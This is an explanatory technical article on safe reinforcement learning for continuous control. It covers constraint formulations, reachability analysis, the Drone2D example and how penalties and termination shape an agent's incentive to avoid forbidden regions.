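# Safe reinforcement learning in continuous control with forbidden regions and limits on time in unsafe zones

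## The problem and a worked example: a drone and four forbidden circles

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. Engineers use the technique to steer robots, drones and vehicles. Researchers call these tasks continuous control because positions, speeds and motor commands vary smoothly. Safe reinforcement learning requires the learned behaviour to satisfy rules as well as score highly.

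Many of the rules concern places. A drone must stay out of the space that a building occupies, and a robot arm must not reach into the area where somebody is working. An *unsafe region* is a set of states that the machine must not enter or must not stay in. Some rules forbid entry altogether. Others allow a short visit; for example, a drone may be allowed to cross the edge of restricted airspace if it leaves at once. Both kinds of rule must be stated exactly before anyone can train a machine to obey them or check whether it does.

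### States, actions, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the program that makes decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation, and picks an *action*. For a drone, the state might be its position and perhaps its velocity and the wind, and an action might be a push in some direction. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be random, assigning a probability to each possible action. In continuous control, the policy is usually a neural network, because no table could list every position.

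If the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, this arrangement is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP by five parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

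An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, with each later reward shrunk by one more factor of γ:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains by collecting it sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step, which gives an agent with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second a horizon of about two seconds. A collision well beyond the horizon hardly lowers the return of the action that made it unavoidable, which is one reason a high-scoring agent can still be dangerous.

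### Costs and budgets

The simplest way to keep a drone out of a building is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it enters. If the penalty is small, the drone may still get more total reward by cutting through the building. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a weighted sum of reward and penalty needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent will respect the constraint.

The usual alternative is for the environment to return a *cost* separately from the reward. The cost is positive when the agent is in violation and zero otherwise. A *cost budget* d is the maximum expected total cost allowed per episode. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within d. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*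 (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration.

A small invented example shows how the budget affects the best policy. Suppose that a drone has two routes to its goal. The short one cuts through a forbidden circle and has a return of 10 and a cost of 1. The long one avoids the circle and has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. With a budget of 0.25, the best policy chooses at random, taking the short route on one flight in four, for an average return of 7. Altman showed as a general result that an optimal policy for a CMDP may have to randomise in this way. The policy solves the problem as posed, even though a quarter of its flights enter the circle. With a budget of zero, the drone can take only the long route, and its return is 6, which is 4 less than if it ignored the circle.

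### Four kinds of safety rule

A budget on expected cost is one of several ways to write a rule. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the constraints in the literature into seven formulations. Three matter most for unsafe regions, and we add a fourth kind of rule, about time, that is not among the seven. In the formulas below, E is the average over all episodes a policy could produce, P is probability, and U is the unsafe region.

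The commonest rule limits the expected total cost:

E( c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … ) ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, which for an unsafe region can be 1 inside and 0 outside. The left side has the same form as an expected return, so methods that estimate and improve returns apply to it almost unchanged. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the formulation's popularity. But discounting makes late violations count less towards the budget. With γ = 0.99, a step inside the region at time 200 counts as 0.13 of a step.

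A second rule bounds the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

P( sₜ is in U for at least one t ) ≤ δ

This form suits a spacecraft landing or a walking robot, where a single failure ends the task and the number of time steps spent in the failed state doesn't matter. It is hard to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work on it relies on approximations or special assumptions.

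The third rule allows no violation at any step:

P( sₜ is outside U ) = 1 for every t

This is a *hard constraint*. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples such as a car that must always keep a minimum distance from obstacles and a drone that must stay between a minimum and maximum altitude. They say such constraints are much harder to learn than cumulative ones, and that designers often enforce them with an external component that blocks unsafe actions. Wachi and colleagues expect constraints that hold with probability one to make the agent safer but usually reduce its reward.

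The fourth rule concerns several steps together, which makes it a *temporal constraint*. Let I(t) be 1 if the agent is in the unsafe region at step t and 0 otherwise. A limit of k steps inside over any window of w steps reads:

I(t) + I(t+1) + … + I(t+w−1) ≤ k for every t

Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study the general form, in which every block of w consecutive actions must belong to a permitted set. The rule applies to each single step when w = 1 and to the whole run when w equals the run's length. Their setting is a bandit problem, where actions earn rewards but do not move the agent between states, so their theorems do not transfer directly to a moving drone. In both settings, however, whether the next step is allowed depends on the last few steps, so a drone cannot determine what it may do from its position alone.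 Hosseini and colleagues handle this by treating the most recent w − 1 actions as the state. A simpler time limit appears in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), where an unmanned aircraft must leave a restricted operating zone within two time steps.

One policy can be safer than another under one of these rules and less safe under a different one. An example uses three imaginary policies for a drone and a window rule that permits at most one step inside the forbidden circles in any five consecutive steps.

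| Policy | Flights that enter the region | Steps inside on each such flight | Average steps inside per flight | Meets the window rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 in 100 | 20 in a row | 0.2 | No |
| B | 1 in 5 | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | None | 0 | 0 | Yes |

An undiscounted budget of 0.2 admits all three policies. A 5% bound on the probability of violation admits A but rejects B, while the window rule admits B but rejects A. Only C satisfies the hard constraint. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of steps in violation. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of entry can therefore guarantee it by setting an undiscounted budget of 0.01, though this excludes some policies that meet the 1% limit.

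When the limit is zero, the first three rules are equivalent. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. On paper, then, a budget and a hard constraint differ only in the number on the right-hand side. But for an algorithm that works from estimates of an average, a limit of zero is much harder to meet than a limit of 25.

### Safety during training and afterwards

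None of the four formulas specifies when the rule starts to apply. An agent learns by trying actions, and at first it does not know which ones are dangerous. We can require only that the finished policy be safe, or also that the agent commit no violations while it learns. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

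The choice of safety rule tends to go with the choice of when it must hold. In Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms, only one of the methods that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. For the rule that binds at every step, seven of the eight listed works have one. However, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks compare only the return and the cost of the final policy. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time, but an agent that learns on a physical drone can break it during training.

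### Two ways for an episode to end

An episode can end because of something that happened in it or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning environments, calls the first *termination* and the second *truncation*. The learning algorithm has to treat the two differently, although they look alike from outside.

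Most algorithms learn a *value* for each state, an estimate of the return still to come. After a step with reward r that leads to a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target. The target is r + γ·v(s′), where v(s′) is the current estimate for the new state. If the episode has terminated, the target is r alone, because no later reward exists. If the episode was only truncated, the target must keep the γ·v(s′) term, because the task could have continued.

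Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a car race. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent may cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the point with two states. In state A, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step. When the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait and jump at the last one. Without a time limit and with γ = 0.99, the same jump is worth 1 − 99 = −98. A programmer who records time-outs as terminations is therefore training the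 agent for the wrong problem, one that ignores any penalty after the time-out. Handling time-outs correctly can make a large difference. By keeping the value estimate at each time-out, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps.

### The Drone2D environment

A small simulated world called Drone2D involves all of these concepts. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), a paper about safety specifications that no controller can satisfy, uses Drone2D as an illustration and describes it in full in an appendix.

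The drone is a point in a square arena, 21 units on a side. It has to reach a goal at a random position. Four circles of radius 3.5 are off limits, with centres at (5.5, 8), (5.5, 13), (15.5, 8) and (15.5, 13). If the drone hits one, the episode terminates as a failure. At each step the agent chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, one for each axis, and the environment multiplies them by a time step of 0.5. Wind then adds a random amount of up to 0.6 in either direction on each axis, every value in that range being equally likely. For the horizontal coordinate the rule is

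xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5·aₜ + w

and the vertical coordinate follows the same rule. The agent can thus move the drone by at most 0.5 per axis per step, and the strongest gust exceeds the strongest move.

The reward depends only on the distance D from the drone to the goal:

r = −0.0005·D − 0.0001

The reward is negative everywhere and rises as the drone gets closer to its target. The small constant encourages the agent to finish quickly. The formula has no bonus for arrival and no separate penalty for a collision.

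The drone has little room to move. The two circles on the left overlap, as do the two on the right, so they form two tall obstacles, each 7 units wide and 12 high. The corridor between the obstacles is 3 units wide at its narrowest. The gaps along the left and right walls are 2 units wide, and those at the top and bottom are 4.5. The circles cover about 32% of the floor. The appendix does not exclude goals inside the circles, and with such a goal the task would contradict the safety rule.

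Rodríguez and colleagues end the episode when the drone collides with a circle. They also state a temporal rule that the drone may be inside the circles on at most one of any five consecutive steps. Because the first contact ends the episode, the drone can never spend a second step inside, so the temporal rule adds no restriction. It would matter only in a version of the environment where the episode continues after the drone enters a circle.

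The description is also inconsistent about the drone's dynamics, which affects what readers can learn from the example. The text calls the actions accelerations and includes a velocity in the state, but the printed equations contain no velocity. They add the action, times 0.5, directly to the position, so the action is effectively a velocity. A drone that follows these equations has no momentum and can stop its own motion at any step. If the actions were accelerations, a drone moving at speed 2 would need four steps of full braking to stop, so being outside every circle would not guarantee that it could avoid the next one.

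The wind model is similarly unclear. The text describes the wind as a force that affects velocity, but the equations add it to the position without multiplying it by the time step. If it were scaled like the action, the largest gust would shift the drone by 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the agent would be stronger than the wind. The state includes the wind, but the equations do not make clear whether the agent observes the gust about to hit the drone or the one that has just passed. The formula for the combined unsafe zone also contains a notation error. It joins the four circles with "and", which would describe points that lie in all four, and no such points exist. The surrounding text makes clear that the zone is the union of the circles.

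### Questions that the example raises

The first question is whether, under the equations as printed, any policy can keep the drone out of the circles forever, and if so, from which starting positions. If no policy can, training cannot help. The second question is whether ending the episode at a collision deters the drone from crashing. Every step brings a negative reward, so the agent may lose less by crashing early. If a penalty is needed to prevent this, how large must it be, and would an extra reward term based on the distance to the nearest circle work better?

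Rodríguez and colleagues interpret the window rule as a ban on staying inside for more than one consecutive step, but this may not be equivalent to allowing one step in five. It is also unclear what a drone should do once it has used up its allowance. A filter between the policy and the motors might replace any action that leads into a circle, but it would take a proof to show whether such a filter can exist here and what it would have to assume about the wind.

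Measurement raises further questions. The drone's position updates in jumps of up to 1.1 units per axis, so it can cut through the edge of a circle between two steps without being recorded inside it. How many collision-free flights would justify the claim that a policy never collides? If the drone keeps a safe margin in a corridor 3 units wide, how much longer are its routes and how much return does it lose? Would any of the answers hold for a machine that has mass and delayed sensors and flies in real gusts?

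## Mathematical results on never entering a forbidden region

To stay out of a forbidden region, an agent must also avoid states outside the region from which it cannot avoid entering. For example, a vehicle may be outside the region but moving too fast to stop before it reaches the boundary.

A car on a straight track approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, which gives 100/10 = 10 metres. If it is 12 metres from the wall, it can stop with 2 metres to spare. At 8 metres it has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it, and even under full braking it hits 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 metres, and a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act adds another 4 metres.

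In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call such states "safe-but-infeasible" and show how they can mislead a learner. Suppose engineers record a robot's movements as training data and stop the robot whenever it gets close to an obstacle. The recordings contain no collisions, so every state in them looks safe. But in some of the final states, the robot's inertia would have carried it into the obstacle if the engineers had not stopped it.

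### The feasible set and the reachability value

The *feasible set* contains the states from which at least one policy can avoid violation forever. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b). This set is usually smaller than the space outside the forbidden region. An agent under a hard constraint has to stay inside the feasible set, because every policy eventually leads to a violation from the states outside it.

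The feasible set can be computed with a *reachability value function*. It starts from a number h(s) that is positive when state s violates the rule and zero or negative otherwise. In the definition that Xue and colleagues use, the value of a state is the worst h on the path ahead, under the policy that makes this worst moment as mild as possible:

V(s) = min over policies of ( max over t of h(sₜ) ), starting from s₀ = s

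This value depends only on the worst moment, unlike a return, which adds up rewards over time. A state is feasible exactly when V(s) ≤ 0.

For the car, let h be minus the distance to the wall. Full braking is the best policy, and the value is V = v²/(2b) − d, where d is the current distance. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, V is −2 because the car can stop 2 metres from the wall. At 8 metres and the same speed, V is +2 because the car needs 2 more metres to stop. The sign of V shows whether the state is feasible, and its size gives the margin.

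### The Bellman equation for reachability

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. To derive one here, split the path into its first moment and the rest. The worst h on the whole path is the larger of h(s) and the worst h from the next state onwards. The agent's choices cannot change h(s), so the minimum applies only to the second part:

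V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. When the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, full braking for a tenth of a second leaves it 7.025 metres away at 9.5 m/s, where the value is 9.025 − 7.025 = 2. Coasting for the same time leaves it 7 metres away at 10 m/s, where the value is 3. The smaller value is 2, which is greater than h(s) = −8, so the value of the original state is 2, as before.

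The equation also has a version for sets. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) work backwards from the end of an episode. They start with the set of unsafe states and add every state in which every action could lead to a state already in the set. They call the added states "potentially unsafe". Repeating this once per time step gives all the states from which no policy can rule out a violation before the episode ends.

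Control engineers have long computed such values on a grid of states, in a field called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. This growth is the main reason for learning the function from samples instead.

### Why learning uses a discount, and what it distorts

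The Bellman equation above has more than one solution. For example, if h never exceeds 25, the function that equals 100 in every state also satisfies it, because the larger of h(s) and 100 is always 100. A learning algorithm that starts with too high a guess may therefore never correct it. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) notes that the undiscounted method needs a specific starting guess to converge to the right answer.

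Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the usual remedy, a discounted equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

Each update now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction. The equation therefore has one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, which makes the discounted value the average of the worst violation up to a random stopping time.

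A violation that lies far ahead may come after the random stop, so the discounted value understates it. The size of the error depends on how the programmer codes h. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. With this coding, a state from which a violation is unavoidable in exactly n steps has the discounted value

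V = 26·γⁿ − 1

The true value is 25 for every n. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value turns negative once n exceeds 324, and the learner then counts an infeasible state as feasible. With γ = 0.9, this happens once n exceeds 30. If the programmer codes a violation as 1 instead of 25, the limit for γ = 0.99 falls from 324 steps to 68. The discounted value is never higher than the true one, so the error is always in the dangerous direction, making the feasible set look too large. Xue and colleagues' theorem that their method recognises every infeasible state therefore holds only for a large enough γ.

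Moving γ towards 1 removes the distortion but slows learning. Shrinking an initial error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds of updates with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues separate the two effects by using one parameter for accuracy and another for stability.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead discount h itself. In the notation used here, their value for avoiding a region is the largest γᵗ·h(sₜ) on the path, again minimised over policies. Multiplying by γᵗ does not change the sign of h, so every infeasible state has a positive value, however far in the future the violation occurs. They prove that the corresponding update is a contraction.

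Over an unlimited horizon, however, the term γᵗ·h(sₜ) in their formula tends to zero on any path that stays safe, so every feasible state has a value of exactly zero and the margin disappears. An infeasible state 1,000 steps from its violation has a value of 25 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.001. An exact computation can distinguish this from zero, but a neural network's ordinary approximation errors would probably hide the difference.

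### A zero budget and a hard constraint

The equivalence between a cost budget of zero and a hard constraint has a short proof. With a cost of 1 inside the unsafe region U and 0 outside, suppose that a policy satisfies

E( c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … ) = 0

No term is negative, so each must have an expected value of zero. Hence γᵗ·P(sₜ is in U) = 0 for every t, and since γ is positive, P(sₜ is in U) = 0. The probability of ever entering U is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is zero, so the agent stays out with probability one. Conversely, a policy that stays out with probability one has zero expected cost.

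A positive budget d guarantees only that P(sₜ is in U) ≤ d/γᵗ, a limit that loosens as t grows. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, a policy may enter the region in every episode if it waits until step 459 and stays for one step, or remain inside forever if it waits until step 917. Even an undiscounted budget limits only the probability of a violation.

The proof also fails if costs can be negative. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give the example of a cost that is −1 in odd-numbered episodes and +1 in even-numbered ones. The total over 100 episodes is zero, although half of them violate the constraint. They prevent this by counting only the positive part of each cost.

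### Worst-case, almost-sure and finite-horizon safety

When wind or other disturbances affect the outcome, "never enters the region" can mean several things. *Worst-case safety* means that no sequence of disturbances within a stated range can make the system enter the region. *Almost-sure safety* means that the system has zero probability of entering the region when the disturbances follow a stated distribution. *Finite-horizon safety* covers only a fixed number of steps, and designers often combine it with a small permitted probability of failure.

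For the worst case, the Bellman equation gains a maximum over the disturbance w:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over w of V(s′) }

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a game in which the disturbance can respond to the agent's actions but not anticipate them. Its discounted equation also averages over random next states, which can hide a risk. Under Keswani and colleagues' coding, a state with a 3% chance of a violation at the next step and no danger otherwise has an average of 0.03 × 25 − 0.97 = −0.22, so it counts as feasible even though it is neither safe in the worst case nor almost surely safe.

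Worst-case and almost-sure safety nearly coincide if the random disturbance can take any value in the stated range. Any violation happens after finitely many steps, so if one sequence of disturbances forces a violation by some margin, sufficiently similar sequences do too, and together they have a positive probability. That probability may be extremely small, so finite-horizon safety can lead to a very different conclusion.

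### Can any policy keep the Drone2D drone safe?

In Drone2D as printed, the strongest gust moves the drone by 0.6 per step on each axis, while the drone can move itself by at most 0.5. At (10.5, 8), the drone is in the middle of the corridor at its narrowest, with a circle 1.5 units away on either side. If the wind blows to the right at full strength and the drone pushes back as hard as it can, it still drifts 0.1 units per step and touches the right-hand circle after 15 steps. An adversary controlling the wind can also cancel any attempt to leave the corridor vertically, because the strongest gust exceeds the drone's own movement on that axis too.

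The figure of 15 is for a drone that knows the direction of each gust before it acts. If it can only react afterwards, the first gust moves it by 0.6 and contact follows after ten steps. Xiong and colleagues' backward method also gives ten steps. Each step backwards in time widens the dangerous area by 0.1 units on each side of the corridor. After nine steps the free strip is 1.2 units wide, the same as the range of a gust, from −0.6 to 0.6. Wherever the drone aims, some gust can then take it out of the strip, so the strip disappears at the tenth step.

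The adversary can force the drone into a circle from any starting point, not only from the corridor, because it can shift the drone by 0.1 units per axis in any direction, whatever the drone does. From the corners, which are the points furthest from the circles, reaching the nearest circle takes 47 steps. The worst-case feasible set is therefore empty, so training cannot produce a policy that satisfies the hard constraint.

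Rodríguez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an automated search for sequences of gusts that the drone cannot withstand. In one example, the wind is too strong for any response. In another, the drone recovers from one gust, and then a stronger one from the opposite direction pushes it into an obstacle. They consider such sudden reversals unrealistic and suggest using the examples to decide which winds to exclude, so that a provably correct safety filter becomes possible.

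A small restriction on the wind would make the safety problem solvable. If gusts could not exceed 0.5, a drone in the middle of the corridor could undo each one at the next step and would never be more than 0.5 units off centre. The same holds under the alternative reading of the wind, which limits gusts to 0.3, so whether the problem has a solution depends on which reading is used.

If the wind is random instead, the drone is very unlikely to touch a circle. Suppose the drone tries to hold its place at (10.5, 8) and corrects for each gust after feeling it. Only gusts above 0.5 in one direction leave an uncorrected remainder. Such a gust has a probability of one in twelve, and the remainder is at most 0.1 per step. To reach a circle, the drone would have to meet a long run of gusts close to the maximum. A standard exponential bound for random walks puts the probability of contact below 10⁻¹⁶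 at any given step and below 10⁻¹³ over an episode of 1,000 steps.

Almost-sure safety still fails because, from every position, some sequence of gusts pushes the drone into a circle, and the probability of such a sequence never falls below a fixed positive number. Given unlimited time, the drone will therefore hit a circle with probability one, so no policy in Drone2D can meet a cost budget of exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, however, holding position in the corridor meets a budget of 10⁻¹⁴.

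In practice, most of the risk comes from goals right beside a circle. If the drone hovers 0.3 units from the nearest edge, the next gust has a little under a one in four chance of carrying it inside.

### Learning without violations from a known safe start

Even when a safe policy exists, a learner has to find it, and may have to stay safe while it searches. Theorists measure the reward lost in this search by *regret*, which is how much less total return the learner gets over K episodes than the best safe policy would. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

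Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, consider an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the agent does not know the rewards, the costs or the effects of its actions. It does know one policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the budget τ. Their algorithm uses this policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then inflates its estimates of both reward and cost, which makes rarely tried actions look more rewarding but also more dangerous. It picks the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the budget.

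With high probability, the algorithm has "zero constraint violation" in every episode, meaning that the *expected* cost of each policy it uses is at most the budget τ. Individual episodes can still enter the unsafe region. The theorem also does not extend to a budget of zero, because it requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and expected cost cannot be negative.

Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K, the regret is at most of the order of

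H³·√(S³·A·K) / (τ − c⁰)

for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The bound grows without limit as the known policy's cost approaches the budget. It is also very loose for problems of ordinary size. Take a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, 50 steps per episode and a margin τ − c⁰ of 0.1. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound says nothing useful until about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ episodes, since before that it exceeds the largest regret that any learner could have. The value of the theorem is to show that learning within a positive budget is possible in principle.

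*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, violates no constraint at any step of any episode. Like the method of Xiong and colleagues, it works backwards from the end of the episode, and it allows an action only if every state the action could lead to is safe as far as the agent can tell.

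The guarantee requires substantial prior knowledge. The agent must know a set of safe transitions that covers one complete policy, and which states each action could lead to, though not their probabilities. After every step it also receives a noisy reading of how close it came to the limit. Shi and colleagues assume that the true safety value is a linear function of known features, so the agent can use readings from safe transitions to estimate the safety of untried ones. A sensor that reports only whether the drone is inside a circle would not warn the agent that it is approaching the edge, because the reading is the same at 5 units away as at 0.1.

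Their regret bound grows like √K divided by a *safety gap* Δ, which is roughly the distance between the limit and the riskiest step of the known safe behaviour, minus an allowance for uncertainty about the next state. They also prove that every safe algorithm has a regret of at least H/(24Δ²) in some environments. With H = 50 steps per episode, this is about 208 units of reward for a gap of 0.1 and 833 for a gap of 0.05, so a learner that starts with less room for error has to give up more reward. But this part of the lower bound does not grow with K, so it remains open whether the √K term also has to depend on the gap.

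Shi and colleagues' theorem cannot apply to Drone2D as printed. They point out that if every state can eventually lead to every other, no algorithm can avoid the unsafe ones. Similarly, the wind can carry the drone from anywhere into an unsafe circle, so the learner has no safe set of transitions to start from.

### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot be sure of avoiding violations while it learns. For example, the drone may have to go left or right first in one of two possible worlds. Only left leads into a forbidden circle in the first world, and only right does in the second. The agent has no information to tell the worlds apart before it moves, so any algorithm must choose left with the same probability p in both. The chance of a violation is then p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so it is at least one half in one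 of them. A simulator, a map or a tested backup controller can help only because it gives the agent information before that first move.

Without such information, a learner can still limit its total violation. Wei and colleagues assume that every state has at least one safe action but that the agent does not know which. Their algorithm tries risky-looking actions early to find out quickly which ones are unsafe. Its total violation grows at most like √K, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate in general. Their assumption excludes the car 8 metres from the wall, which has no safe action.

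Xiong and colleagues allow such states and require only that the agent does not start in one. Their algorithm starts by treating every action as safe and adds to its list of dangerous states as it gathers experience. Over T total steps, the violation grows roughly like √(S·T), which matches their lower bound in both S and T.

If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts. This should suit forbidden circles, where a drone is either inside or outside. But the bound includes a term of order S²·A·H², which is 10⁸ for the 10-by-10 grid with four actions and 50 steps. The actual number of violations may be far lower, but the bound alone gives no assurance to anyone planning to train on a physical drone.

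## Mathematical results on ending episodes, penalties and distance-based rewards

Many environments end the episode when the agent enters an unsafe region. No reward follows termination, so a terminal state, such as one in which a drone has crashed, has a value of zero. Whether this discourages the agent from entering the region depends on the rewards it would have collected by continuing.

Suppose that a crash ends the episode, the agent receives a reward of +1 at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Surviving forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a crash lowers the agent's future return by 100. If the reward is instead −1 at every step, surviving forever gives a return of −100, so a crash raises the future return by 100. With the same environment and termination rule, the sign of the reward determines whether the agent has an incentive to avoid crashes or to cause them.

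### Why crashing pays in Drone2D

The printed reward in Drone2D, −0.0005·D − 0.0001 at distance D from the goal, is always negative and includes no crash penalty or arrival bonus, although Rodríguez and colleagues' code may differ. Take a drone 10 units from its goal that flies straight there at 0.5 units per step. With no wind and no discounting, and assuming that the episode ends on arrival, its return is

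−0.0005·(10 + 9.5 + … + 0.5) − 20·0.0001 = −0.0545

If the drone instead swerves into a circle on its fourth step, its return is

−0.0005·(10 + 9.5 + 9 + 8.5) − 4·0.0001 = −0.0189

The crash scores 0.0356 higher because it avoids the penalties for the rest of the flight. A straight flight at this speed with D units left adds a total penalty of 0.0005·D² + 0.00045·D, and D is 8 after four steps. Reaching the goal and entering a circle both stop the penalties, so the best policy under this reward is to do whichever adds the smaller total penalty.

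A crash penalty above 0.0356 reverses the preference in this example (0.0335 is enough with γ = 0.99). Deterring a crash on the first step requires a penalty of 0.0494, because crashing then avoids more of the flight. Detours raise the required penalty further. The distance penalty for a single step in the arena is at most about 0.015, because the goal is never more than 29.7 units away. A crash penalty of 1.5 therefore outweighs the total distance penalty for any remaining flight of up to 100 steps.

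The designer could also add a survival bonus of 0.015 to every reward, which would make them all positive. A collision would then end the drone's future rewards, but so would reaching the goal. A drone hovering half a unit from its goal would receive 0.01465 per step, for a discounted total of 1.465 with γ = 0.99, whereas finishing would give it 0.01465 only once, so it would never finish.

### How large a penalty must be

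Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty that makes every safe action better than every unsafe one. In their set-up, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. This is equivalent to ending the episode with a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). They assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it follows within H* steps. The condition is

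C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step.

The proof compares the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one. At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action collects r_max for H* steps and −C afterwards, which is worth

( r_max·(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H* ) / (1 − γ)

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever. At worst, it receives r_min at every step, for a discounted return of r_min/(1 − γ). The condition comes from requiring the first quantity to be smaller than this return.

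If every reward is −1, the formula requires C > 1, so each step in the unsafe state must have a lower reward than an ordinary step. If every reward is +1, the formula requires only C > −1, so plain termination (C = 0) is enough. When rewards are positive but vary, plain termination may fail, because the formula guarantees safety with C = 0 only if r_min exceeds r_max·(1 − γ^H*).

For example, the car from the previous section brakes at 5 m/s², so it can stop within 2 seconds from any speed up to 10 m/s. With steps of 0.1 seconds, H* is 20. If driving fast earns 1 per step, crawling earns 0.1 and γ = 0.99, then driving fast for 20 steps and hitting a wall is worth 18.2, while crawling safely forever is worth 10. The agent therefore prefers the crash, even though no reward is negative.

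The required penalty grows quickly with H*, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the single penalty at the crash must exceed 22 for the car at 10 m/s and 49 at 20 m/s, where H* is 40. For a system whose violations can be 500 steps ahead, it must exceed 15,000.

For Drone2D without wind, the unsafe step leads directly into the circle, so H* is 1 and the formula gives a single penalty of 1.51, which is 45 times the 0.0335 needed in the example flight. The bound is loose because it assumes that the safe alternative is to stay forever in the corner furthest from the goal.

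### Unknown dynamics and random outcomes

The condition above ranks actions by their true optimal values, which the agent can compute only if it knows the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues therefore add a theorem for an agent with a learned model. The model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and the set must contain the true next state. The agent gives each action a pessimistic value based on the worst state in its set. If some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. Far from the training data, the predicted sets have to be large, and there may be no action that meets the condition.

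Their practical algorithm, however, averages the predictions of several models instead of using the worst one, which they found too conservative and harmful to exploration. The theorem does not cover this version.

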